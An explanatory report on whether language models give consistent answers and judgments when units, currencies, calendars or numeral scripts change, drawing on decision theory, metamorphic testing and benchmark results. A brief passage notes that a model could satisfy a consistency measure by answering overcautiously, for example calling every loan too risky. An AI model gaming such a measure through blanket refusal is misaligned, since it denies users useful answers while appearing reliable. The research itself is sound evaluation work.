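# Do AI judgments stay the same when units, calendars, currencies and numerals change?

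## When do two differently written questions ask the same thing?

A language model is a computer program that takes in a piece of text, called the prompt, and produces a likely continuation of it. People use such models for advice on loans, medicines, contracts and much else. They write quantities in whatever form they are used to: metres or feet, dollars or rupees, Gregorian dates or dates in the Hijri (Islamic lunar) calendar, the digits 0–9 or the digits of Devanagari, the script of Hindi. A model has representation invariance if it gives the same answer or judgment when someone changes the form of the quantities in a question without changing what the question asks. Any test of invariance must first establish that the rewritten question still asks the same thing, which is often harder than it looks.

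Suppose a small lender asks a model, "Is it too risky to lend 5,000 US dollars to a shopkeeper who must repay the whole sum by 31 March 2027?" Other lenders might write the sum or the date differently.

| What changes | How the detail then reads |
|---|---|
| Number words | five thousand US dollars |
| Numeral script | ५,००० US dollars |
| Smaller unit | 500,000 US cents |
| Currency | 450,000 Indian rupees, at 90 rupees to the dollar |
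| Currency and digit grouping | 4,50,000 Indian rupees |
| Calendar | a day in Shawwal, the tenth month of the Hijri year 1448 |
| Fiscal year | by the end of India's fiscal year 2026–27 |

The version in cents clearly describes the same loan. The rupee version describes it only at a particular exchange rate, and the Hijri version only if the reader knows which authority's calendar applies.

### Tokens and sampling

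Before a language model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or a few digits. *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compares how different tokenizers split the same number. OpenAI's GPT-4o receives 922,436.38 as five tokens: 922, a comma, 436, a point and 38. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro receives each digit separately. If the same number is written with Indian digit grouping, as 9,22,436.38, GPT-4o receives 9, 22, 436 and 38, with the punctuation marks between them. Two ways of writing one number are therefore different inputs, and nothing in how the model works guarantees that it will give the same answer to both.

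The model then assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The software can always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or it can sample, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. When it samples, a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Reddy and colleagues settled on a temperature of 0.7 to get models to produce rare digits and 0.3 to get them to copy a number format faithfully.

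A model may answer the same prompt differently on two runs because of sampling. Greedy decoding reduces this repeat noise but doesn't always remove it. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) reran ten prompts under greedy decoding on each of five systems. Four systems reproduced every answer, while the fifth, Mistral Small 4, changed one answer from 33.79 to 33.7925. So if a model approves a loan in dollars and refuses it in rupees, a single run of each does not show that the currency caused the difference.

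### The question and the sentence

Philosophers of language distinguish a question from the sentence that expresses it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, the logicians Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel held that a question is abstract and that the sentence with the question mark is only its written form. In an influential 1984 theory, Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof proposed that a question divides all the ways the world might be into groups that do not overlap, one for each complete answer. On this view, two sentences express the same question if they divide those possibilities in the same way.

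The theory handles units well. "How long is the board in metres?" and "How long is the board in centimetres?" ask the same thing because both put every possible length in its own group. "How long is the board to the nearest metre?" groups together lengths that the other two separate, so it asks something different. "Is the loan above 5,000 dollars?" and "Is the loan above 450,000 rupees?" set the same threshold only when the exchange rate is 90 rupees to the dollar.

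It works less well for "Is the loan too risky?" There are two groups, yes and no, but the line between them depends on a standard of risk that the question doesn't state. One could argue that mentioning rupees brings in an Indian lender's standard, in which case changing the currency would change the question.

### Invariance, equivariance and orbits

Write *x* for a prompt, *f* for the model and *g* for a rewriting, such as replacing metres with centimetres. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues for training models to be consistent, define invariance as

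*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*.

The model gives the same output whether or not somebody has rewritten the prompt. The lender's question calls for this, since "yes" and "no" carry no unit. A question whose answer does carry a unit calls for equivariance, where the answer changes form exactly as the question does:

*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *g*′(*f*(*x*)).

Here *g*′ is the change that the rewriting should make to the answer, such as turning 2 metres into 200 centimetres. It can differ from *g*. For example, converting the sides of a room from metres to centimetres multiplies each length by 100 but the floor area by 10,000. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) treats invariance as the special case in which *g*′ leaves the answer unchanged.

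Whether an experiment tests invariance or equivariance depends on where the experimenter makes the change. Atta-Duncan restates the lengths in a word problem in centimetres but still asks for the total in metres, so the right answer stays the same and the experiment tests invariance. Bui, Park and colleagues (2025), in *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, ask for a country's GDP per capita in each of 112 currencies. The right number changes with the currency, so this experiment tests equivariance.

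The orbit of a question is the set of all its equivalent versions. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023) writes it as {*gx* | *g* ∈ *G*}, where *G* is the set of permitted rewritings. In mathematics, where the term comes from, *G* has to be a group, so every rewriting must have another that undoes it. Conversion between metres and centimetres meets this requirement, but many ordinary changes of notation don't. 1/2 can be rewritten as 0.5, but 1/3 has no finite decimal form, and rounding can't be undone. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) offers a looser formulation that fits language better. It groups equivalent prompts into classes and requires consistent outputs within each class. Atta-Duncan does much the same. Each problem comes with a list of the rewritings that apply to it exactly, and the versions they produce make up its orbit.

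The equals sign in these formulas can also be read in more than one way. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) requires only that two solutions mean the same, so "36.3 metres" and "36.30 m" would count as one answer. When answers are sampled and can vary between runs, it may make more sense to compare how often each answer appears. An invariant model that calls the loan too risky in seven runs out of ten when the sum is in dollars would do so about as often when the sum is in cents.

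### Invariant but wrong

A model's answers can be invariant, meaning the same for every version of a question, and still be wrong. In one of Atta-Duncan's problems, a carpenter cuts 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long, and the model has to find the total length in metres. Mistral Small 4 multiplied 11 by 330 and answered "3630 meters"; the right answer is 36.3. If it had also answered 3,630 metres when the boards were "3.3 metres long", its answers would have been invariant but wrong.

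Atta-Duncan counts such cases separately and finds them rare for simple arithmetic, making up at most 0.3% of orbits in any of the five systems. There is no reason to expect them to be equally rare for judgments. A model that calls every loan too risky is perfectly invariant but useless to a lender. Pres and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal, warning that a model could satisfy a consistency measure by giving overly cautious answers.

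Overall accuracy can stay steady even when many individual answers change, so steady accuracy does not establish invariance. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) tested models on logic problems before and after equivalent rewriting. When "if P then Q" was rewritten as "not P, or Q", 12.5% of answers went from correct to incorrect and 10.8% went the other way, so most of the changes cancelled out in the overall score. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with paraphrases in *Same Question, Different Answers*. Overall accuracy typically moved by no more than 5 percentage points, while as many as 23% of questions received a different grade after rewording.

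Unlike correctness, invariance can be tested without an answer key. A tester can check whether a model gives the same verdict on the shopkeeper's loan in dollars and in cents without knowing whether the loan is too risky. But because such judgments have no answer key, the tester may have no way of noticing an answer that is invariant but wrong.

### Exact, contextual and apparent equivalence

Two versions of a question are exactly equivalent when a fixed conversion relates them. Atta-Duncan uses five kinds of pair: 0.5 and 1/2, 25% and 0.25, 8,230 and 8.23 × 10³, 12 and twelve, 2 metres and 200 centimetres. A program generates every version from the same exact fractions, so no one has to judge whether two of them match. Numbers written in different digit scripts are also exactly equivalent, but someone still has to make sure the characters are right. Reddy and colleagues wrote 336 sums in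 20 scripts besides 0–9, and accepted a rendering if it passed at least two of four checks, by readers of the script, Google Translate and two language models.

A paraphrase is not guaranteed to ask the same thing as the original. Faghih and colleagues checked each rewording with a language-model judge and then with an automatic test of whether each sentence implied the other. They also asked human annotators whether about 1,250 pairs "ask the exact same thing", and reported agreement of 92–98%. That is good for paraphrase, but it leaves a few doubtful pairs in every hundred, which matters when the effect being studied is also a few percentage points.

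Contextual equivalence holds only given some further fact. The clearest example is currency, where two amounts are equal only at a particular exchange rate. Bui and colleagues took 2021 GDP figures from the World Bank and converted them at the International Monetary Fund's monthly average exchange rates for that year. Each dollar figure had up to twelve legitimate counterparts in each currency, and they used whichever rate was most favourable to the model. This is generous, but it avoids penalising the model for using a different month's rate. A prompt that asks for a judgment can avoid the problem by stating the rate and its date.

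Similarly, 31 March 2027 falls in Shawwal 1448, but the day of the month depends on when the relevant authority declares that Shawwal began, and authorities in different countries sometimes differ by a day. "The end of the fiscal year" means 31 March for the government of India and 30 September for the US federal government. In Belnap and Steel's terms, a question presupposes whatever must be true for it to have a correct answer, so a question with a deadline at "the end of the fiscal year" presupposes one country's rule.

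Even units of weight can depend on context. A catty is 500 grams in mainland China and about 605 grams in Malaysia. Bui and colleagues named the country of origin alongside some traditional units, which makes the original and converted questions exactly equivalent.

Apparent equivalence covers pairs of questions that look alike but may ask different things. Rounding is the mildest form. A 60-kilogram patient weighs 132.28 pounds, so rounding to 132 pounds puts the patient just below a dosing cut-off of 60 kilograms. Other cases come from ambiguous notation. "1.234" is a little over one in the United States and one thousand two hundred and thirty-four in Germany, and "03/04" is 4 March or 3 April. Reddy and colleagues included the sum 922.436,38 + 4.359 among their problems. The comma in the first number shows that the points separate thousands, so a careful reader can tell that the second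 is 4,359. On its own, "4.359" would be ambiguous. The researchers dropped 55 problems because they could not assign the numbers consistently to one of their six formats.

Rewriting a quantity can also change what a reader infers from it, even when the amount stays the same. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that two logically equivalent wordings are equivalent in information only if the listener can learn nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. A lender who writes "500,000 cents" instead of "5,000 dollars" names the same sum, but the odd unit may suggest that the lender wants the loan to look large. Whether a judgment may properly respond to such a hint is a question about norms, and people can disagree about it even when they agree that the sums are equal.

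Language is a further complication because people who change currency often change language too. An experiment that compares dollars in English with rupees in Hindi cannot show which change affected the answer. Bui and colleagues therefore kept their main prompts in English and tested other languages separately. This precaution seems justified, because accuracy rose substantially when Reddy and colleagues kept the digits of a sum the same and translated only the word for the operation, such as "plus", into a language that uses those digits.

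### Calculation, recall and judgment

Tests of invariance also differ in whether the model has to calculate, recall or judge. In a calculation, the prompt contains everything needed for the answer. If the shopkeeper repays 5,000 dollars in ten equal parts, each is 500 dollars, or 45,000 rupees at the rate given. Recall requires a fact about the world that the model must have learned in training, such as the average income in the shopkeeper's country. In a judgment, the model has to weigh things up because neither the prompt nor a reference book settles the answer. Whether the loan is too risky is a judgment, as are most questions about what something is worth, whether an act is wrong, or how likely an event is.

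A model's performance on one kind of task is a poor predictor of its performance on another. Faghih and colleagues tested recall with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and calculation with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and 94.0% of the GSM8K problems. The older GPT-3.5 was also less stable on the factual questions. Its answer to the original wording differed from its majority answer across paraphrases on 21.8% of them, compared with 12.7% of the mathematical ones.

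A single question can also involve more than one of the three. A model that can give a country's GDP per capita in dollars still has to multiply by an exchange rate to give it in Eritrean nakfa, so a wrong answer may reflect poor recall or poor arithmetic. Bui and colleagues found that the largest models they tested could often reach the right answer when they first stated the figure in the usual unit and then converted it.

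Both problems also affect judgments, which have a further problem of their own. A model might refuse the rupee loan because it misconverted the sum. It might also convert the sum correctly, and say so when asked, yet still treat 450,000 rupees as a bigger gamble than the equivalent 5,000 in another currency. An arithmetic test would detect only the first failure. Most of the available evidence concerns that failure, because published tests of calculation and recall far outnumber tests of judgment.

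## Should a judgment ever depend on the units it is stated in?

Suppose a model approves the shopkeeper's loan when the application gives the sum in dollars but rejects it when the sum is in cents. Most people would call this a fault. It violates extensionality, a principle from decision theory, the study of how a rational agent would choose. The principle requires equivalent descriptions of a problem to lead to the same choice. Most decision theorists accept it, but some psychologists and philosophers do not. Their objections are stronger for a change from dollars to rupees than for a change from dollars to cents.

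### Extensionality

The economist Kenneth Arrow (1981), in *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, described extensionality as "so elementary that we hardly notice it". Arrow's example is a consumer whose income doubles at the same moment as every price. The consumer can afford exactly the same goods as before, so economists expect the same purchases. If *x*(*p*, *m*) stands for what the consumer buys at prices *p* with income *m*, then

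*x*(*λp*, *λm*) = *x*(*p*, *m*) for every positive number *λ*.

Doubling every price and income sets the multiplier *λ* to 2. Restating them in rupees, at 90 to the dollar, sets it to 90. A consumer who bought less rice after either change would be reacting to the numbers themselves, since the budget still buys as much as before.

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call the same principle invariance. They list four main principles behind expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, and note that theorists have disputed some of them but have all accepted invariance. By their definition, two descriptions should lead to the same choice if the decision maker would, on reflection, see them as describing the same problem, even if no such reflection takes place. A lender who would agree that 500,000 cents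 is 5,000 dollars should therefore reach the same verdict whichever unit is used, even if nobody does the conversion.

People often break the principle. Arrow cites an experiment on treatments for lung cancer, as do Tversky and Kahneman. Some respondents read that, of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through it and 34 are alive after five years. Others read that 10 die during or just after surgery and 66 are dead after five years. Both groups also read matching figures for radiation therapy, which carries no immediate risk of death but has a worse five-year outcome. Tversky and Kahneman report that 18% preferred radiation when they saw survival figures and 44% when they saw mortality figures. Arrow reports that physicians shifted too, with the share choosing surgery falling from 84% to 50%.

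Tversky and Kahneman point out that invariance would hold if people converted every version of a problem to one standard form before judging it. People automatically do something similar with what they see, so a white circle still looks round and white from a sharp angle in dim light. They largely do the same with what they hear, but not with choices.

### A theorem about reformulation

Extensionality is usually one assumption among several. *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference* (Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) examines how much follows from a single requirement of this kind. The paper is about inference, or how to estimate something from incomplete information, rather than choice.

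Their example is a building with three floors, which have four, three and two rooms. The task is to estimate how many people are in each room from partial information. Suppose we learn that 5 people are on the first floor and between 7 and 12 are on the other two floors together. If the first floor turns out to have 7 people instead, the estimates for the other floors should not change, because the two facts are unrelated. If the information concerns only whole floors, the estimate for each floor should be the same as if rooms had never been mentioned. The proportion of a floor's people in each room should also not depend on the floor's total, since a fact about a whole floor gives no information about how people are divided among its rooms.

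Trésor and colleagues prove that any method of inference that respects such reformulations must work in one particular way. It starts from a reference estimate *Q* and, among all the estimates *P* that fit the information, picks the one that differs least from *Q*. The measure of difference must be an *f*-divergence, which has the form

*D* = Σ *P* · *f*(*Q*/*P*),

where the sum runs over the rooms and *f* is a strictly convex function. Two further conditions, which keep information about totals separate from information about proportions, leave only one option, the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ *P* log(*P*/*Q*). If the method must also ignore the names of the rooms, *Q* has to treat all rooms alike. Five people on the first floor then become an estimate of 1.25 people in each of its four rooms.

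In the same formula, counting people in dozens divides every *P* and every *Q* by 12. The ratio *Q*/*P* stays the same and *D* shrinks by a factor of 12 for every candidate, so the same candidate wins. This works only if the reference estimate is converted along with the new information. A lender who converts a loan into rupees but still uses a dollar-based sense of what counts as a large sum has, in effect, converted *P* but not *Q*.

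The theorem shows that requiring invariance determines almost the whole method of inference. But it assumes invariance, so it gives someone who doubts invariance no reason to accept it. It also doesn't settle whether a loan is too risky or a wage unfair, because those judgments depend on values as well as estimates.

### Steering, unequal treatment and safety tests

There are also practical reasons to want invariance that don't depend on a theory of rationality. If a model's verdict changes with the unit, whoever chooses the unit has some control over the verdict. A borrower could submit the same application in dollars, cents and rupees and keep the most favourable answer. Every application would be accurate, so checking the facts would not expose the trick. Running each prompt several times and taking the majority answer would not help either, because that reduces random variation between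 runs but does not remove a consistent effect of the unit.

The way choices are presented can lead people to pick a worse option. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. That pair is better however the gamble turns out, and people always chose it when they saw the combined figures. Forecasts that shift with the format are similarly vulnerable, because an opponent can place a set of bets against them that wins whatever happens.

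Format effects can also be unfair. Most people write in the currency, calendar and numerals they use at home, so a bias against a format disadvantages the people who use it. Suppose two shopkeepers with identical finances apply for loans, one in dollars and the other in rupees. Random errors would give both the same risk of an undeserved refusal, but a bias against rupees would always put the Indian shopkeeper at greater risk. Models are also less accurate in some currencies than in others, which could add to the disadvantage.

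Developers have another reason to care, because they test models for dangerous behaviour before release. A model that warns a user who plans to take 8 grams of paracetamol a day, well above the usual adult limit, may not warn one who plans to take 8,000 milligrams. Testing every format is impractical, because five units, three calendars and the 21 numeral scripts that Reddy and colleagues used would alone give 315 versions of each question. If testers can show on a sample of questions that the format makes no difference, a result in one format becomes good evidence about the others.

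These are reasons to make invariance an aim of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. But they all apply only when the unit is irrelevant to the judgment, and sometimes the unit is relevant.

### What a choice of format can reveal

Sher and McKenzie (2008) set out the objection clearly in *Framing Effects and Rationality*. A listener can draw different conclusions from two logically equivalent statements, A and B, because the listener learns both that the statement is true and that the speaker chose to say it. "The speaker said A" is not equivalent to "the speaker said B".

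The choice of unit can be evidence about a fact that matters to the decision. If speakers are more likely to choose one of two units when the fact is true than when it is false, hearing that unit should make a listener more confident of the fact than hearing the other. Imagine a lender whose loans are all repayable in dollars but whose application form accepts either dollars or rupees. Half the applicants earn dollars and half earn rupees. Of those who earn dollars, 90% fill in the form in dollars, compared with 30% of those who earn rupees. A form in dollars then has a 75% chance of coming from someone who earns dollars, while a form in rupees has only a 12.5% chance. A borrower who earns rupees and owes dollars will find the loan harder to repay if the rupee falls. If the form doesn't ask which currency applicants earn, a careful lender therefore has a reason to treat the two applications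 differently.

Sher and McKenzie still require invariance, but only across descriptions that are logically equivalent and convey the same information. Levy (2022) similarly argues in *Framing provides reasons* that a description can be implicit testimony, which a rational agent should take into account. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015) goes further and denies that invariance across logically equivalent descriptions is a general norm of rational behaviour.

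A change from metres to centimetres reveals much less about the writer than a change of currency, but it can indicate how precise a figure is. Round numbers are often approximations. Someone who describes an alcove as 2 metres wide has probably rounded, while someone who writes 200 centimetres may well have measured to the nearest centimetre. A model asked whether a wardrobe 198 centimetres wide will fit should therefore be more cautious when the alcove's width is given in metres. Conversion can also add false precision, as when "about 30 metres" becomes 98.43 feet. A tester can remove the difference by stating the margin of error in both versions.

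This objection implies that an invariance test could mislead a model in the way a visual illusion misleads people. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, use the psychologist David Funder's distinction between errors, which violate a rule in an artificial experiment, and mistakes, which have consequences in ordinary life. Funder's examples include visual illusions. In one that McKenzie and colleagues reproduce, two drawn tabletops have the same dimensions on the page, but one looks longer because in a real room it very likely would be. In an invariance test, the currency carries no information about any borrower because the tester picked it, but the model can't tell this from the prompt.

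That would be a good defence of a model that treats rupees and dollars differently, and testers can check it. If the model is inferring the borrower's income from the currency, its verdicts should agree once the prompt states the income and the currency it is earned in. The defence is weaker when the writer has something to gain. If borrowers learn that the lender prefers forms in dollars, those who earn rupees will use dollars too. Once everyone does so, the lender can learn nothing from a form in dollars, and the chance that the borrower earns dollars is back to 50%.

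### What the judge knows

Mandel (2022) argues in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference* that the descriptions in framing experiments are sometimes not equivalent, in which case different answers are not evidence about rationality. For example, a debt of 5,000 dollars and a debt of 450,000 rupees, both due on 31 March 2027, are worth the same if the exchange rate stays at 90 rupees to the dollar. If the rupee falls to 95 to the dollar, the dollar debt costs 475,000 rupees. A lender may reasonably judge the two debts differently because they are different contracts. This doesn't apply if the debt is in dollars and the application merely gives its value in rupees.

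A person or model judging two equivalent descriptions may not know that they are equivalent. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, allow for this by treating "90 of 100 patients live" and "10 of 100 patients die" as separate sentences with no automatic connection. Each decision maker has a theory, the set of statements he or she takes to be obviously true. The two sentences are equivalent for that person only if the theory includes the rule that *k* patients live exactly when 100 − *k* die. They prove that anyone who satisfies their consistency axiom must be indifferent between options that are equivalent under his or her own theory, but the axiom does not require indifference between options that are equivalent only under someone else's.

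A model's judgment can reasonably change with the units when the model lacks the information to convert between them. This happens when the conversion depends on an exchange rate from after the model's training, or on a particular authority's decision about when a Hijri month began, and the prompt doesn't supply it. Missing information doesn't excuse treating metres and centimetres differently, since any current model can state that conversion.

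A harder case is a model that gives the right conversion when asked but doesn't use it when making a judgment. Tversky and Kahneman's definition counts this as a failure, because reflection would reveal the equivalence. One could instead say that the model is applying a theory that leaves out the conversion, and that its judgments are consistent with that theory. Tversky and Kahneman's standard seems better for a system that advises other people, because a borrower gains nothing from consistency with a theory that leaves out a conversion the model can do.

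### Preferences that depend on the description

The objections so far concern information, but the philosopher Bermúdez (2022) argues in *Against extensionality* that it can be rational to value an outcome differently under two descriptions even when one knows that they describe the same thing. In Aeschylus's play, Agamemnon must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia or abandon his fleet. He prefers following the goddess Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter, though he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. He argues that in a sufficiently complex situation, each description brings out real reasons that the other hides, and a rational person should respond to all of them.

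In *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, Weisel and Zultan (2022) reply that this confuses preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes. On their view, Agamemnon can value obedience and abhor murder without giving the same act two different ranks.

Even if Bermúdez is right, the argument gives little support to judgments that change with the unit. It is hard to think of a reason that someone would notice in centimetres but miss in metres. The argument is more plausible for currencies. A reader may compare a wage of 300 rupees a day with local prices, but compare the same wage written as 3.33 dollars with pay in the United States. Both comparisons could matter to whether the wage is fair. But Bermúdez's rational decision maker considers the problem under every relevant description, and a model that makes only the comparison suggested by the user's currency fails to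 do this.

McKenzie and colleagues offer a different defence, which applies to any unit. Extensionality assumes that one option is best or that the options are exactly equal, but people's values are often too imprecise for that. Suppose someone gives one quality of a product between two and three times the weight of another. A product that scores 5 on both is then better than one that scores 4 on the first quality and 6 on the second. Compared with one that scores 4 and 7.5, it is better if the weight is above 2.5 and worse if it is below, so this person's values don't determine which of the two is better. Switching between them when the description changes would not be an error, because neither choice is worse.

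Some loans are surely borderline in this sense, and a model that approves such a loan in dollars and rejects it in cents has not necessarily given a wrong answer either time. The practical arguments still apply, however. It may not matter what decides an arbitrary choice that one person makes for himself, but it matters a great deal if the currency decides thousands of arbitrary choices that a model makes about other people, because the same people will lose each time. The model could avoid this by saying that the case is borderline however the amounts are stated. Imprecise values also don't justify a reversal on a loan that is clearly good or clearly bad.

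It is unclear how far people endorse extensionality. Bermúdez says that participants in the classic experiments typically back away from their answers when someone points out the inconsistency. McKenzie and colleagues cite more recent findings that participants often see nothing unreasonable in answering differently, and that arguments for and against invariance barely change their views. What people would accept on reflection therefore supports the norm less than it once seemed to. For AI systems, the arguments from manipulation, fairness and testing are probably stronger.

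### A norm for units and formats

A model should give the same judgment on two versions of a question if a fixed conversion relates them, or if the prompt supplies the fact that makes them equivalent. There are four exceptions:

- The two versions imply different degrees of precision, as "2 metres" and "200 centimetres" can.
- The currency, calendar or unit is part of the thing being judged. A debt that the borrower must repay in dollars is not the same as a debt in rupees.
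- The writer's choice of format is evidence about something relevant that the prompt leaves open, such as the currency of a borrower's income. The model should then say what it has inferred, so that the user can correct it.
- The model doesn't know the fact that links the two versions, such as an exchange rate. It should ask for the fact or say what it is assuming.

If a verdict changes between dollars and rupees, a tester can check whether one of these exceptions explains the change by adding the same details to both versions: the exchange rate and its date, the currencies in which the borrower earns and must repay, and how exact the figures are. If the verdicts still differ between the two currencies over repeated runs, the model has violated the norm.

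## How is invariance measured, and what can distort the measurement?

A tester can check whether a model meets this norm by giving it several versions of one question and comparing the answers. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed this kind of check for programs whose output is hard to verify. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network nobody may know the shortest distance from *x* to *y*, but if every link works in both directions, the distance from *y* to *x* must be the same. If the program gives two different distances, at least one is wrong.

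A rule like this is known as a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication, which for two inputs is

*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂)).

If the inputs are related by *R*ᵢ, the outputs must be related by *R*ₒ. For the shopkeeper's loan, *R*ᵢ could be "the second prompt gives the same sum in cents" and *R*ₒ "the two verdicts match". As Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable*, somebody has to write the rule only once, and a program can then apply it to millions of prompts.

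*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted the idea to language software in a testing method called CheckList. Its invariance tests change a detail that shouldn't affect the output. When the researchers swapped place names in tweets about airlines, Google's commercial tool for telling positive from negative text failed 20.8% of the tests. CheckList also has directional tests, which make a change with a known effect. For instance, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its rating more positive.

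Such tests raise many false alarms when applied to ordinary language. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 of them on three language models, using paraphrases, typing errors, synonyms and other rewritings. On average 18% broke the expected relation, but in a sample of these that the researchers checked by hand, only 62% were real faults. The most common cause of the false alarms was a bad rewriting, such as a simulated typing error that turned "capital" into "apitpul". Exact conversions avoid this problem, because 2 metres is always 200 centimetres.

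### Scoring an orbit

When a problem has a known answer, the test has five steps:

1. Write a base problem and calculate its answer exactly.
2. Generate the orbit by rewriting the quantities.
3. Put each version to the model in a separate conversation, so that it can't copy an earlier answer.
4. Convert every answer to the same unit and number format.
5. Compare the converted answers with one another and with the right answer.

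This table shows made-up answers to the earlier carpenter's problem, with 11 boards of 3.3 metres each and the total wanted in metres.

| Version | Model's answer | In metres | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 boards of 3.3 metres | 36.3 metres | 36.3 | yes |
| 11 boards of 33/10 metres | 363/10 metres | 36.3 | yes |
| 11 boards of 330 centimetres | 3,630 metres | 3,630 | no |
| eleven boards of 3.3 metres | 3,630 centimetres | 36.3 | yes |

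Four scores summarise the results for a set of *N* problems. Let *c*(*i*, *g*) be 1 if the model answers version *g* of problem *i* correctly, and 0 otherwise. Let *s*(*i*) be 1 if all the converted answers to problem *i* are the same, and 0 if any of them differs or is unreadable.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Correctness of version *g* | Σ *c*(*i*, *g*) / *N*(*g*), where *N*(*g*) is the number of problems that have this version |
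| Orbit correctness | Σ *C*(*i*) / *N*, where *C*(*i*) is the product of *c*(*i*, *g*) over all versions of problem *i* |
| Orbit invariance | Σ *s*(*i*) / *N* |
| Invariant-but-wrong rate | Σ *s*(*i*) · (1 − *C*(*i*)) / *N* |

In the carpenter's orbit, the four values of *c* are 1, 1, 0 and 1. Their product *C* is 0, and *s* is also 0 because one answer differs, so the problem adds nothing to the last three scores. If the model had answered 3,630 metres every time, *C* would still be 0 but *s* would be 1, and the problem would count towards both orbit invariance and the invariant-but-wrong rate. An orbit of correct answers is always invariant, so orbit invariance is the sum of orbit correctness and the invariant-but-wrong rate.

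Jawandhia, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry*, call orbit correctness "Invariance@3" and orbit invariance "Consistency@3". They wrote each of 158 school geometry problems in three forms: ordinary description, coordinates and vectors. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 60% of the problems in ordinary description but only 40.1% in all three forms, so about a third of its successes depended on the form. It gave the same answer to all three versions of 63.1% of the problems, so 23% of its orbits (63.1% minus 40.1%) were invariant but wrong.

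That is far above the 0.3% that Atta-Duncan found for simple arithmetic. Cho and colleagues also found that in about 27% of their tests on language tasks, the model answered the original question wrongly but the expected relation still held. Agreement between versions therefore seems to be a much weaker sign of correctness on harder tasks.

Orbit scores also depend on how many versions each orbit contains. A model with an independent 2% chance of getting each version wrong will get a whole orbit right 96% of the time with two versions, but only 82% with ten. Orbit scores from studies with different orbit sizes therefore can't be compared directly.

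### A worked case with 8,600 prompts

Atta-Duncan applied this method to arithmetic word problems. A program generated 3,600 base problems by putting numbers into six templates, such as adding two volumes or multiplying the length of a board. Each problem had one prompt in standard form, and each of the five kinds of rewriting added 1,000 more, for a total of 8,600 prompts.

Five downloadable models answered every prompt once under greedy decoding: Alibaba's Qwen3.5 4B, Qwen3.5 9B at two levels of precision, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral Small 4. All were quantized, which means their weights, the learned numbers that define a model, were stored less precisely to save memory. The table gives percentages.

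| | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B, 4-bit | Qwen3.5-9B, 8-bit | GPT-OSS-20B | Mistral Small 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in standard form | 99.3 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 96.9 |
| Scientific notation | 98.5 | 90.2 | 88.6 | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| Smaller unit | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 97.1 | 69.9 |
| Fractions | 91.5 | 92.8 | 91.0 | 99.5 | 87.4 |
| Percentages | 98.8 | 97.7 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 91.4 |
| Number words | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 100 | 99.7 |
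| Orbit correctness | 96.3 | 94.2 | 93.5 | 98.1 | 84.8 |
| Orbit invariance | 96.3 | 94.2 | 93.5 | 98.1 | 85.1 |
| Invariant but wrong | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.28 |

Mistral Small 4 failed to give matching answers on 15% of orbits, although all five systems would have appeared to have more or less mastered these problems if tested only in standard form. The orbits were small, averaging 2.4 versions each, and no problem had all six versions.

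The largest effect came from units. On the 1,000 problems that had a version in a smaller unit, Mistral Small 4 got 98.0% right in standard form and 69.9% after conversion. It solved 288 problems only in standard form and 7 only in the smaller unit. If the unit made no difference, the two counts would be about equal.

Of the 301 wrong answers to converted problems, 265 were off by an exact power of ten. In the real carpenter's problem, Mistral Small 4 correctly worked out 3,630 centimetres but gave 3,630 metres as its final answer. Relabelling like this explains errors by a factor of 100 or 1,000, the only conversion factors in the benchmark, but not the 96 answers that were off by a factor of 10. Those suggest that the model was also misplacing decimal points. The errors were concentrated in two templates. Accuracy fell to 44% for multiplying a length and 61% for taking a fraction of a capacity,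 compared with 98% for adding volumes.

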